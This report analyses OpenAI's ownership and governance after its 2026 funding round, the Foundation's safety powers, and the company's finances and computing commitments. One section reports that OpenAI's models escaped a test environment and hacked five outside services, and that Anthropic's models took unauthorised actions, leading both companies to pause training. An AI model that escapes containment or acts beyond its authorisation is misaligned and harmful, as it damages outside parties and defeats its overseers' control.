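A spreadsheet that circulated online in April gave different percentages, including 26.79% for Microsoft and 25.8% for the Foundation, according to Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure*. Those are close to the holdings before the round, yet the spreadsheet also lists Amazon and Nvidia as new owners. Particle's *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft's 17x Gain* describes the spreadsheet as a reconstruction that an investor posted on X, so Microsoft's own figure is much better evidence.

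The Foundation's stake could be a little below 22.3%. In February The Information reported that the Foundation might sell several billion dollars of its shares to financial investors as part of the round, according to The Decoder. This would have limited dilution for other shareholders, because those investors would have bought existing shares instead of new ones. A $5 billion sale would have reduced the Foundation's stake by about 0.6 percentage points.

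The Foundation could also gain shares through its warrant, but only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A rise of that size from the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion would make the company worth over $5 trillion.

### How the Foundation keeps control

The Foundation's power comes from its Class N common stock. As long as it holds that stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records what OpenAI promised the state before the reorganisation. Further dilution would not change this, even if the Foundation's stake fell to 5%.

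The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or issue more Class N stock. It needs the same approval to create any other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B common stock. So OpenAI couldn't have offered Amazon a vote on directors in return for $50 billion unless the Foundation agreed.

The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint directors but does not use the word "sole" when describing removal. Other shareholders may therefore have some power to remove a director, although the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

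A bigger weakness is that the Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also joined the company's board in October 2025, including Altman, whom the Foundation is supposed to oversee. One of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year, which would still leave six in common. If the Foundation wanted to overrule the company, most of its directors would have to overrule a board they also sit on. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance".

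Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits critical of the reorganisation, asked whether the Foundation was real or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The Foundation is legally much more than that, but its independence in practice depends on whether a few people are willing to act against a company they also help to run.

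### The promises on safety

OpenAI's status as a public benefit corporation gives its mission only limited protection. Its directors must weigh the mission against shareholders' returns and the interests of other people the company affects, but Delaware law doesn't say how much each should count. In a private company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors balance these interests. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion.

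The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a stricter rule for safety. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If a new model would bring in $1 billion a month but tests suggested that it could help criminals break into hospital computers, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the revenue, while directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh it against the danger.

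However, a director could raise the financial arguments that the rule excludes by presenting them as arguments about OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. The director could argue, for instance, that a long delay would harm the mission by helping a less careful rival or leaving OpenAI without money for research. OpenAI made a similar connection in February, when it wrote that the new funding would help it "move faster on our mission".

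The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The reorganisation terms also required a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a Foundation director who may attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

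California and Delaware also kept some oversight. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a significant reduction in its Class N rights. Delaware gets advance notice of major governance changes. The notice gives both states time to go to court, but no power to veto the changes themselves.

### What the new investors can do

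Amazon's letter shows that OpenAI created two kinds of preferred stock for the round, Series C and Series C-NV. "NV" probably means non-voting, although Amazon did not publish a definition. Companies often create a non-voting class for investors that want the same financial rights but have legal or regulatory reasons to avoid holding votes.

Amazon agreed to buy Series C shares, which may carry votes on some matters but are unlikely to carry votes on electing directors, given the Foundation's rights. Under the letter, no investor except the Foundation counts as an affiliate of OpenAI because of its investment. An affiliate here is a person or company that controls another or has the same controller. This supports the view that Amazon did not buy control, but the definition applies only to that letter.

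The main documents on voting are private. They include the certificate for the two share classes, the purchase agreement, a separate "Investment Letter" between Amazon and OpenAI, and probably an investors' rights agreement. Investors' rights agreements often give large investors regular financial information and a right to buy shares in later rounds. Some let an investor send an observer to board meetings or block certain decisions, such as issuing shares that rank ahead of its own. Nothing public shows whether Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank has these rights.

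Microsoft's report suggests that financial rights also vary. Microsoft uses a special method to calculate its share of OpenAI's profit or loss because its "liquidation rights and priorities" differ from its ownership percentage. If OpenAI were wound up, Microsoft might get more or less than its 25% share. The report does not explain whether the difference comes from Microsoft's own shares or from other investors' preferences.

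Investors can also influence OpenAI without votes, because it needs to raise money often and they can decline to buy more shares. Suppliers can apply pressure too, because OpenAI relies on their computing power. Microsoft, for example, recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026.

### Does so much capital weaken the safety mission?

Critics of commercial AI development argue that investors who pay a high price need fast growth, and that delaying a model for safety reasons postpones revenue and may lose customers to a rival. Directors who care about safety might then accept weaker tests or shorter delays without anyone ordering them to. Many OpenAI employees own shares, so the people who build and test the models also have money at stake.

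The Foundation has the same problem. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it needs to sell some or borrow against them to make large grants. If a long safety delay reduced OpenAI's valuation by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion on paper. Altman is an exception because he reportedly holds no equity.

The reorganisation strengthened investors' interest in growth by removing a cap on their profits. Under the old structure, profit above 100 times an investor's original investment would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half the company in exchange for the cap's removal. But the cap would have mattered mainly to early investors, because someone who bought at $852 billion would make a hundredfold return only if OpenAI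 were worth about $85 trillion.

OpenAI replies that commercial success pays for the mission. Taylor made this case in October 2025, when the Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026, a week before the round closed, the Foundation pledged $1 billion, partly to help with job losses from AI (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*). These are large sums for a charity, but $25 billion is about 13% of the Foundation's stake at the March price. Grants to outside groups also do little to make OpenAI's own models safer before release.

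The stronger argument is that the round made OpenAI more independent. A company that is about to run out of cash may have to release a model, while one with plenty can more easily survive a short delay. The round also made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft by adding other large backers. But OpenAI gained this freedom by selling shares at a price that assumes very fast growth, which makes a long delay harder to justify to investors.

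### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this type of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for good results.

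According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, another factor was early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. After the two weeks, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller training.

These decisions are evidence against the strongest form of the critics' argument, that a company with so much investors' money cannot stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), in August OpenAI was seen as preparing to go public, and Anthropic had just insisted it did not need to slow down. OpenAI therefore risked falling behind its closest rival at an awkward time.

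The risk may have been smaller than it looked, because Anthropic had slowed down too, and each company loses less ground when both do. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two weeks later Anthropic disclosed it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Its models had also taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic was planning its own listing, so its pause is further evidence that investors' money does not rule out caution.

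OpenAI's pause doesn't show that it put safety ahead of profit, because both favored a pause. Another attack on an outside company could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and a worse reception for a stock market listing. An investor who cared only about money might also have supported a short pause, since OpenAI could keep selling its existing products throughout. A long and costly delay over a danger the public did not yet know about would be better evidence that OpenAI put safety first.

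The pause also reveals little about whether OpenAI was careful enough beforehand. In an August statement quoted by Constellation Research, OpenAI said that its standards had to stay ahead of the risks and that it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet those standards. That suggests its safeguards had not kept up with its models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers inside the AI companies were also worried. Pressure to grow may have contributed to the problem, but Anthropic's similar incidents suggest that controlling such models is also technically hard.

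The August pause doesn't test the Foundation's control either, because OpenAI described it as the company's own decision, not an order from the Safety and Security Committee. The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, and the July attack happened during testing, before any release.

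## Revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in. If its latest forecasts are right, $122 billion would cover the cash it uses until sometime between the summer of 2028 and the start of 2029.

### What each figure measures

Reports on OpenAI's finances use several measures, which can differ by billions of dollars for the same period.

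| Measure | What it counts | Example from OpenAI | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales in a period that has ended | $10 billion, July to September 2026 | Leak to the press |
| Annualised revenue | Sales in a short recent period, usually a month, multiplied up to a year | $24 billion in March 2026, from $2 billion a month | Company statement of the monthly figure |
| Operating loss | The costs of running the business minus revenue | $13.5 billion, July to September 2026 | Leak to the press |
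| Adjusted operating loss | The same, without pay in shares | $10.9 billion, July to September 2026 | Leak to the press |
| Cash burn | The net cash used up, before counting new money from investors | $3.7 billion, January to March 2026 | Leak to the press |

The most reliable figures for OpenAI's revenue, losses and cash are in its audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which leaked in June. Zitron (2026) published the main numbers in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified them. The quarterly figures for 2026 come from investor documents and unnamed people, so they are a little less reliable. None of these figures comes from a public filing, because the draft S-1 that OpenAI submitted in June is confidential.

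OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, announced that annualised revenue had topped $20 billion that year, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026). Both figures can be right, because annualised revenue projects a full year's sales from a shorter period, and sales grew so quickly that the last month of 2025 was much better than the average month.

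### Revenue and operating losses

The first-quarter figures below come from *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). The second-quarter operating loss comes from *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026), and the adjusted losses for the second and third quarters come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue | Adjusted operating loss | Adjusted loss as a share of revenue |
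|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.8 billion | 237% | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | 160% | Unknown | Unknown |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 163% | About $7.0 billion | About 123% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | 184% | $10.1 billion | 150% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion | 135% | $10.9 billion | 109% |

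The two third-quarter losses, reported three weeks apart, are consistent. The Wall Street Journal reported an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion and $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Together, these equal the $13.5 billion loss that the Financial Times reported in December.

Companies often leave out pay in shares because it uses no cash, but it is still a cost because the new shares dilute existing shareholders. At the March price, $2.6 billion of shares is about 0.3% of OpenAI, or more than 1% a year at that pace. Without share awards, OpenAI would probably have to pay its staff more in cash.

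OpenAI's operating loss is a much more useful measure than its net loss, which includes large non-cash charges. The 2025 net loss of $38.5 billion included a $41.6 billion charge for changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants. These rights to future shares became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treated the increase as a loss. The charge is larger than the net loss because OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion of its losses to other owners of its subsidiaries. The same kind of charge accounts for about $12.4 billion of the $21.3 billion net loss in the first quarter of 2026.

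Some of OpenAI's customers were also its investors. In 2025, SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million. If OpenAI counted all of that as revenue, the payments made up about 9% of the year's total.

### What OpenAI spends its money on

The audited accounts divide OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 into four categories and also give the amount that Microsoft charged in each.

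| Category | Total | Charged by Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $19.2 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Cost of revenue, mostly running models for users | $7.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $5.7 billion | $0.5 billion |
| General and administrative | $1.6 billion | Less than $0.1 billion |
| Total | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion |

Half of everything OpenAI spent in 2025 therefore went to a company that owned about 27% of it.

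Training was probably the largest single cost. Zitron thinks the $10.6 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI for research and development was mostly for training models. The remaining $8.6 billion of research and development spending would then cover researchers' pay, computing from other suppliers and other research expenses.

Serving users cost less than developing the models. The $7.5 billion cost of revenue includes most of the computing behind ChatGPT's answers and probably the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft. The published accounts don't separate the two. If Microsoft's share were 20%, it would have been $2.6 billion, more than a third of the cost of revenue.

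Employee pay is even harder to isolate because it is spread across all four categories. The only known part is stock-based compensation, which was more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.6 billion in the third.

Costs were split in similar proportions in the first quarter of 2026, when research and development made up $8.6 billion of the roughly $15 billion total and cost of revenue made up $3.5 billion.

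Figures conflict on whether serving users became more profitable in 2025. OpenAI's audited accounts imply that its gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after subtracting the cost of revenue, rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. But Babu and Rooprai of Reuters, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI told investors its "adjusted" gross margin fell from 40% to 33% because the cost of running its models had quadrupled.

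The adjusted figures are consistent with each other, since they imply that costs rose fourfold, from $2.2 billion in 2024 to $8.8 billion in 2025. The adjusted measure for 2025 must therefore include about $1.3 billion that the accounts put in another category. Some of that may be the cost of computing for people who use ChatGPT for free, which a company could count as marketing. The accounts are the better guide to profitability because they follow fixed rules and an auditor checked them, but the adjusted figures may better show what it costs to serve all users.

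### Do the losses shrink as OpenAI grows?

Optimists argue that OpenAI's losses will shrink relative to its revenue. Training a model costs the same whether ten million people use it or a billion, so each new customer should help cover that cost.

The annual and third-quarter figures both support this. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026), OpenAI made an adjusted loss of $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. But the ratio had worsened in each of the previous two quarters, so one quarter's improvement doesn't yet establish a trend.

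Research costs have also risen, whereas the argument assumes they stay roughly fixed. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and $8.6 billion in the first three months of 2026 alone. These costs were 147% of revenue in 2025 and 151% in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI could spend less, but it would risk falling behind rivals that kept spending.

OpenAI's loss can also grow while shrinking as a share of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its costs, excluding pay in shares, rose by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that continued until revenue reached $20 billion a quarter, the adjusted loss would fall to 67% of revenue but rise to $13.3 billion. OpenAI could keep lowering the percentage for years without breaking even. To reduce the dollar loss, it has to add less than a dollar of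 costs for each new dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's internal forecasts show it breaking even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to 虎嗅's *OpenAI营收增速放缓亏损扩大，万亿估值面临压力测试* (2026).

### Was annualised revenue $50 billion or $70 billion?

In late September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion, based on information it had given investors. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September, based on documents OpenAI had shared with its backers, according to *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News). AI companies' shares fell sharply after this report (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). OpenAI tried to calm investors with a target for annualised revenue (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure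 investors with annualized revenue target*).

People familiar with the figures attributed the gap to how OpenAI counted sales through partners. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the $70 billion figure came from an attempt to copy the method of its rival Anthropic, because investors wanted to compare the two companies. CNBC, which had reported $68 billion, heard a similar explanation from its own source.

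If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $30, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $30 expense, while OpenAI, for certain partner sales, would record only the remaining $70 as revenue. The developer ends up with $70 either way, so the choice of method changes revenue but not profit. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, under which the treatment depends on who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the service.

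OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion from July to September fits the annualised figure of $50 billion better than the $70 billion one. Annualised revenue of $50 billion means sales of about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August, or $2.9 billion a month. That fits a company that averaged $2.2 billion a month in the spring and was growing quickly. It also fits the annualised revenue of $40 billion that, as 赵 reports in *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced to staff in August. If the $70 billion had been revenue as OpenAI normally records it, September would have brought in $5.8 billion and July and August only $2.1 billion each, less than in the spring. The $70 billion must therefore have included something extra, as OpenAI's defenders said.

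It is harder to tell whether partner sales explain the whole $20 billion. Businesses supplied just over half of OpenAI's revenue, or roughly $25 billion a year at September's pace. Even if all of those sales had gone through partners, the partners would have had to keep more than 40% of what customers paid to explain the $20 billion, and that is a large cut for a distributor. The $70 billion probably included sales from which OpenAI got very little.

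The October figure and the one OpenAI had given investors a month before measured different things, so the $20 billion gap between them, which *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) presents as a shortfall, does not represent lost sales. Investors still had good reason to be annoyed, because OpenAI's own chief revenue officer had told staff in the spring that Anthropic's method overstated revenue, and by September OpenAI was using the same method with investors. It is unclear whether OpenAI explained the change when it gave them the number. Critics were still complaining about its ambiguous annualised figures in December, according to *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026).

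### Anthropic's results

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the spring of 2026, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. The difference in losses was even larger by the third quarter:

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
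| Growth from the previous quarter | Almost 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.567 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Source | Leaks to the press | Filing with the SEC |

OpenAI's operating loss was nearly 24 times Anthropic's. It also exceeded Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding, according to the Financial Times report cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

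OpenAI's figures are less reliable than Anthropic's, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) notes. Anthropic published its figures in the prospectus for its stock market listing, while OpenAI's were leaked. But an error of a few billion dollars would hardly change the comparison, and the reports of the adjusted and full losses support each other.

Anthropic includes its partners' cut of sales in revenue and then records it as an expense, which inflates its lead over OpenAI in revenue but not in profitability. If that cut was still about 27% of Anthropic's revenue, as OpenAI's chief revenue officer had estimated in the spring, excluding it would lower Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $12.4 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

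OpenAI loses more than Anthropic partly because it serves far more people for free. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. Anthropic has had most of its success with businesses that pay for its coding tool, Claude Code.

### Why cash burn caught up with the losses

OpenAI's cash burn was about 40% of its operating loss in both 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. In 2025, it burned $8 billion and had an operating loss of $20.9 billion. In the first quarter of 2026, it burned $3.7 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026), and had an operating loss of $9.3 billion.

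Pay in shares explains some of the difference, and the timing of payments probably explains much of the rest. OpenAI owed Microsoft about $3.7 billion at the end of 2025 for services it had already counted as costs. Customers' annual prepayments have the same effect, because the cash arrives before OpenAI can count it as revenue.

That advantage seems to have disappeared later in the year. On 1 December, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other nine months. If its operating loss was the same in the fourth quarter as in the third, its operating losses over those nine months would be about $39 billion.

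OpenAI was therefore using slightly more cash than it lost, even though billions of dollars of its costs were share-based pay, which uses no cash. It must have been paying for some things before recording them as costs. For example, a company that buys $300 million of equipment with a three-year life pays the full amount at once but usually records a cost of $100 million a year. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) attributes the outflow mainly to OpenAI's computing contracts and its work on hardware, including a chip and a consumer device.

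Judging by its cash balance, OpenAI had received a little under a third of the $122 billion when it announced the round's close. It had $40 billion in cash and securities at the end of December and more than $73 billion at the end of March, despite burning $3.7 billion in between. It must therefore have taken in about $37 billion, presumably most of it from the round. Amazon's $15 billion, about $12 billion from the smaller investors and $10 billion from either SoftBank or Nvidia would add up to that amount, although other combinations are possible.

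### How good OpenAI's forecasts have been

OpenAI has usually earned more than it predicted. Its record on cash is worse.

| | Earlier forecast | Result or latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $10 billion | $13.1 billion (result) |
| Cash burn in 2025 | $9 billion | $8 billion (result) |
| Revenue in 2026 | About $30 billion | $35 billion (forecast) |
| Cash burn in 2026 | $25 billion | $45 billion (forecast) |
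| Revenue in 2027 | Unknown | $105 billion (forecast) |
| Cash burn in 2027 | $57 billion | $40 billion (forecast) |

OpenAI raised its forecast of cash burn for 2026 but lowered its forecast for 2027, so the total for the two years rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion. *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that an older forecast had not shown a burn of that size until 2028. If the new forecast is right, OpenAI is spending much of the money a year earlier than planned.

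OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 is cautious. The company took in $22.4 billion in the first three quarters and needs $12.6 billion in the fourth to meet the forecast. Three months at September's pace would bring in $12.5 billion, so it could almost meet the forecast without further growth.

The 2027 forecast of $105 billion is far more ambitious. OpenAI would need to sell an average of $8.75 billion a month, more than twice what it sold in September. Starting from $12.6 billion in the last quarter of 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 32% every quarter. It grew faster than that in the third quarter of 2026 but by only 18% in the second.

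Costs would also have to grow more slowly relative to revenue. Revenue would rise by $70 billion in 2027 while cash burn fell by $5 billion, so OpenAI's cash spending could rise by only $65 billion, or 93 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The third-quarter figure of $1.24 in extra costs isn't directly comparable because it excludes payments made in advance, but it suggests how much would need to change. Spending could rise more slowly if OpenAI paid some of its 2027 bills in 2026.

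### How long would $122 billion last?

The estimate below starts on 1 April 2026, the day after the round closed. It assumes that OpenAI eventually receives all $122 billion and covers its cash burn with that money alone.

| Period | Cash burn | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | $41.3 billion | $80.7 billion |
| 2027 | $40 billion | $40.7 billion |

If OpenAI still burned $40 billion a year in 2028, the $122 billion would run out at the very beginning of 2029. But OpenAI told investors in July that it expected to use $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, according to Dina. Subtracting the $85 billion now forecast for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for the following three years, an average of about $64 billion a year. At that rate, the money would run out by about the middle of August 2028.

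If revenue in 2027 were 20% below the forecast and OpenAI didn't cut its spending, it would burn $61 billion that year instead of $40 billion, and the money would last only until the spring of 2028.

OpenAI also began 2026 with $40 billion in cash and had received about $11 billion from its next funding round by early November. With both amounts added and its first-quarter cash burn subtracted, its money would last until about the middle of 2029 under the July forecast. It still had more than $100 billion at the end of September, so it was in no immediate danger of running out.

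OpenAI needs to raise money well before its cash runs out. Suppliers and lenders become nervous when a company has only a few months of cash left, and investors can demand a lower share price if it has no alternative. Under the July forecast, OpenAI would have to raise money by mid-2028 if it wanted to keep a year's cash in reserve.

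## What OpenAI has promised to spend on computing

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation put OpenAI's spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, seven times the $122 billion March round. OpenAI had given totals of $1.4 trillion in late 2025 and about $600 billion in February 2026. All three totals are hard to interpret because OpenAI's arrangements range from firm contracts to plans it could still drop.

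### Ambitions, contracts, leases and guarantees

Announcing a goal, such as ten gigawatts of computing by 2030, doesn't oblige a company to meet it. A letter of intent, like the one behind Nvidia's abandoned $100 billion plan, is only slightly firmer, although Lichtenberg (2025) described Nvidia as "pledging" the money.

In a framework agreement, a buyer and a supplier agree on the product, a rough timetable and some of the terms, and the buyer places orders later. A buyer that has ordered one gigawatt of chips under a six-gigawatt framework usually has to pay for only that gigawatt.

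A binding purchase contract requires the customer to pay for what the supplier delivers. Some also set a minimum that the customer owes even if it uses less.

A data-centre lease can cover just the building and its power supply, often for 15 or 20 years. The tenant owes rent once the building is ready and still has to buy or rent the chips that go inside.

A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay the landlord or lender if the tenant doesn't. It adds no computing, and its amount measures the guarantor's risk, not the tenant's spending.

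The table sorts OpenAI's main arrangements into these kinds. CoreWeave is a cloud company that specialises in AI, and Cerebras, Broadcom and AMD design chips. Several of the sums come from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in 杨's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (2026), or from a list of signed contracts in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

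| Company | Kind of arrangement | Sum | Period | Origin of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Contract to buy cloud computing | About $300 billion | About five years, from 2027 | Bernstein, AIStockWire |
| Microsoft | Contract to buy cloud computing | $250 billion | Undisclosed | The companies' October 2025 agreement |
| Amazon | Contracts to buy cloud computing | $138 billion | Seven years for $38 billion, eight for $100 billion | Amazon |
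| CoreWeave | Contracts to buy cloud computing | Up to $22.4 billion | Through 2029 | Bernstein |
| Cerebras | Contract for 750 megawatts of computing | Probably about $20 billion | Through 2028 | Remainder of AIStockWire's total |
| Broadcom | Framework for ten gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs | Undisclosed, perhaps $350 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Outside estimate |
| AMD | Framework for six gigawatts of chips | Perhaps $90 billion | From late 2026 | Outside estimate |
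| SB Energy | Lease of data centres in Ohio | Undisclosed | 20 years, starting in stages from 2028 | None |
| Nvidia | Guarantee of part of the Ohio leases | Up to $105 billion, owed by Nvidia | Up to 20 years per lease | Nvidia |

The first four sums add up to $710.4 billion, $20 billion less than the $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts that AIStockWire counted in November. Most of the difference is probably the Cerebras contract, which press reports valued at more than $10 billion when OpenAI announced it in January. AIStockWire therefore seems to leave out Broadcom and AMD, presumably because no public contract includes a price for those deals.

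Adding up every row would count some computing twice. When Oracle rents computing to OpenAI, its price includes the chips. If some of those are AMD chips, they could be counted in both Oracle's $300 billion and AMD's $90 billion. The Ohio lease and Nvidia's guarantee also overlap, because Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI failed to.

Even the signed contracts may be less firm than they look. According to Bernstein, CoreWeave's $22.4 billion is a maximum, with no guaranteed minimum revenue. OpenAI also pays for most computing only as suppliers deliver it, so if Oracle finished a data centre a year late, OpenAI would generally start paying for it a year later.

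Outsiders can't tell how easily OpenAI could cancel its computing contracts, or whether they are more flexible than Anthropic's. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. Anthropic had to describe its terms when it filed to go public, but OpenAI has not yet published such a filing. Of Anthropic's $671.5 billion in commitments, $441.7 billion is marked non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave the largest deals if a supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it.

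### Was $600 billion a cut?

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, when it expected revenue of more than $280 billion, as Ghaffary reported. It had previously said it was committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on infrastructure. Stan notes that OpenAI presented the lower number as a more moderate plan.

But the two figures cover different periods. Altman had described the $1.4 trillion in November 2025 as commitments over about eight years, while the $600 billion runs only to 2030, or about five years. Spending on new data centres also tends to rise over time, so the last three years could account for most of the total:

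| Spending in the first year | Growth each year | Total over eight years | Total over the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $175 billion | None | $1.4 trillion | $875 billion |
| $76 billion | 23% | $1.4 trillion | $600 billion |
| $40 billion | 40% | About $1.4 trillion | About $440 billion |

The second row fits both of OpenAI's figures, so the company could have given investors the new number without cancelling anything. The third row may be the most realistic, because OpenAI's forecasts imply total cash spending of only about $80 billion in 2026. On that path, spending $600 billion by 2030 would be faster than the original plan.

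The figures may also include different shares of the cost. Suppose a partner spends $50 billion on a data centre that opens in January 2029, and OpenAI rents it for $12 billion a year. A total based on construction costs would include the full $50 billion, while a total of OpenAI's own payments through 2030 would include only two years' rent, or $24 billion. OpenAI has not published a breakdown showing which method it used for either figure.

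The $1.4 trillion was also less binding than "committed" suggests. By the end of 2025, the contracts with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave were worth about $610 billion. Much of the rest was looser plans for chips from Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia. The $610 billion is close to the February target, but the two figures can't cover the same spending, because several of the contracts run past 2030.

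Part of the difference was probably a real cut in planned spending. Nvidia's plan of September 2025 covered at least ten gigawatts, and by February the two companies were discussing five. According to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026), Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total. Five fewer gigawatts would therefore save $250 billion to $300 billion. The change of period could explain the rest of the difference.

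The February target of $600 billion through 2030 may have been a cut, but OpenAI soon raised it. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) puts the target at $750 billion by July. The $856 billion figure comes from a presentation prepared that month for a computing deal and is the latest company figure to become public. It is 43% above the February target, while the revenue forecast for 2030 rose by only 25%, to $350 billion. Stan cautions that the $856 billion covers "infrastructure" as well as computing, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. That could also explain why the two July figures differ by more than $100 billion.

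Bernstein's November estimate was much lower, at $614 billion through 2030, with spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. Bernstein counted only public agreements and assumed that all of them would proceed on time. OpenAI's plan therefore includes about $242 billion that Bernstein could not link to a known agreement. OpenAI may have signed some of those deals privately, but it could probably still cancel or postpone others.

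### Why OpenAI needs someone else's credit

OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. This is unsurprising because the company loses more money than it takes in.

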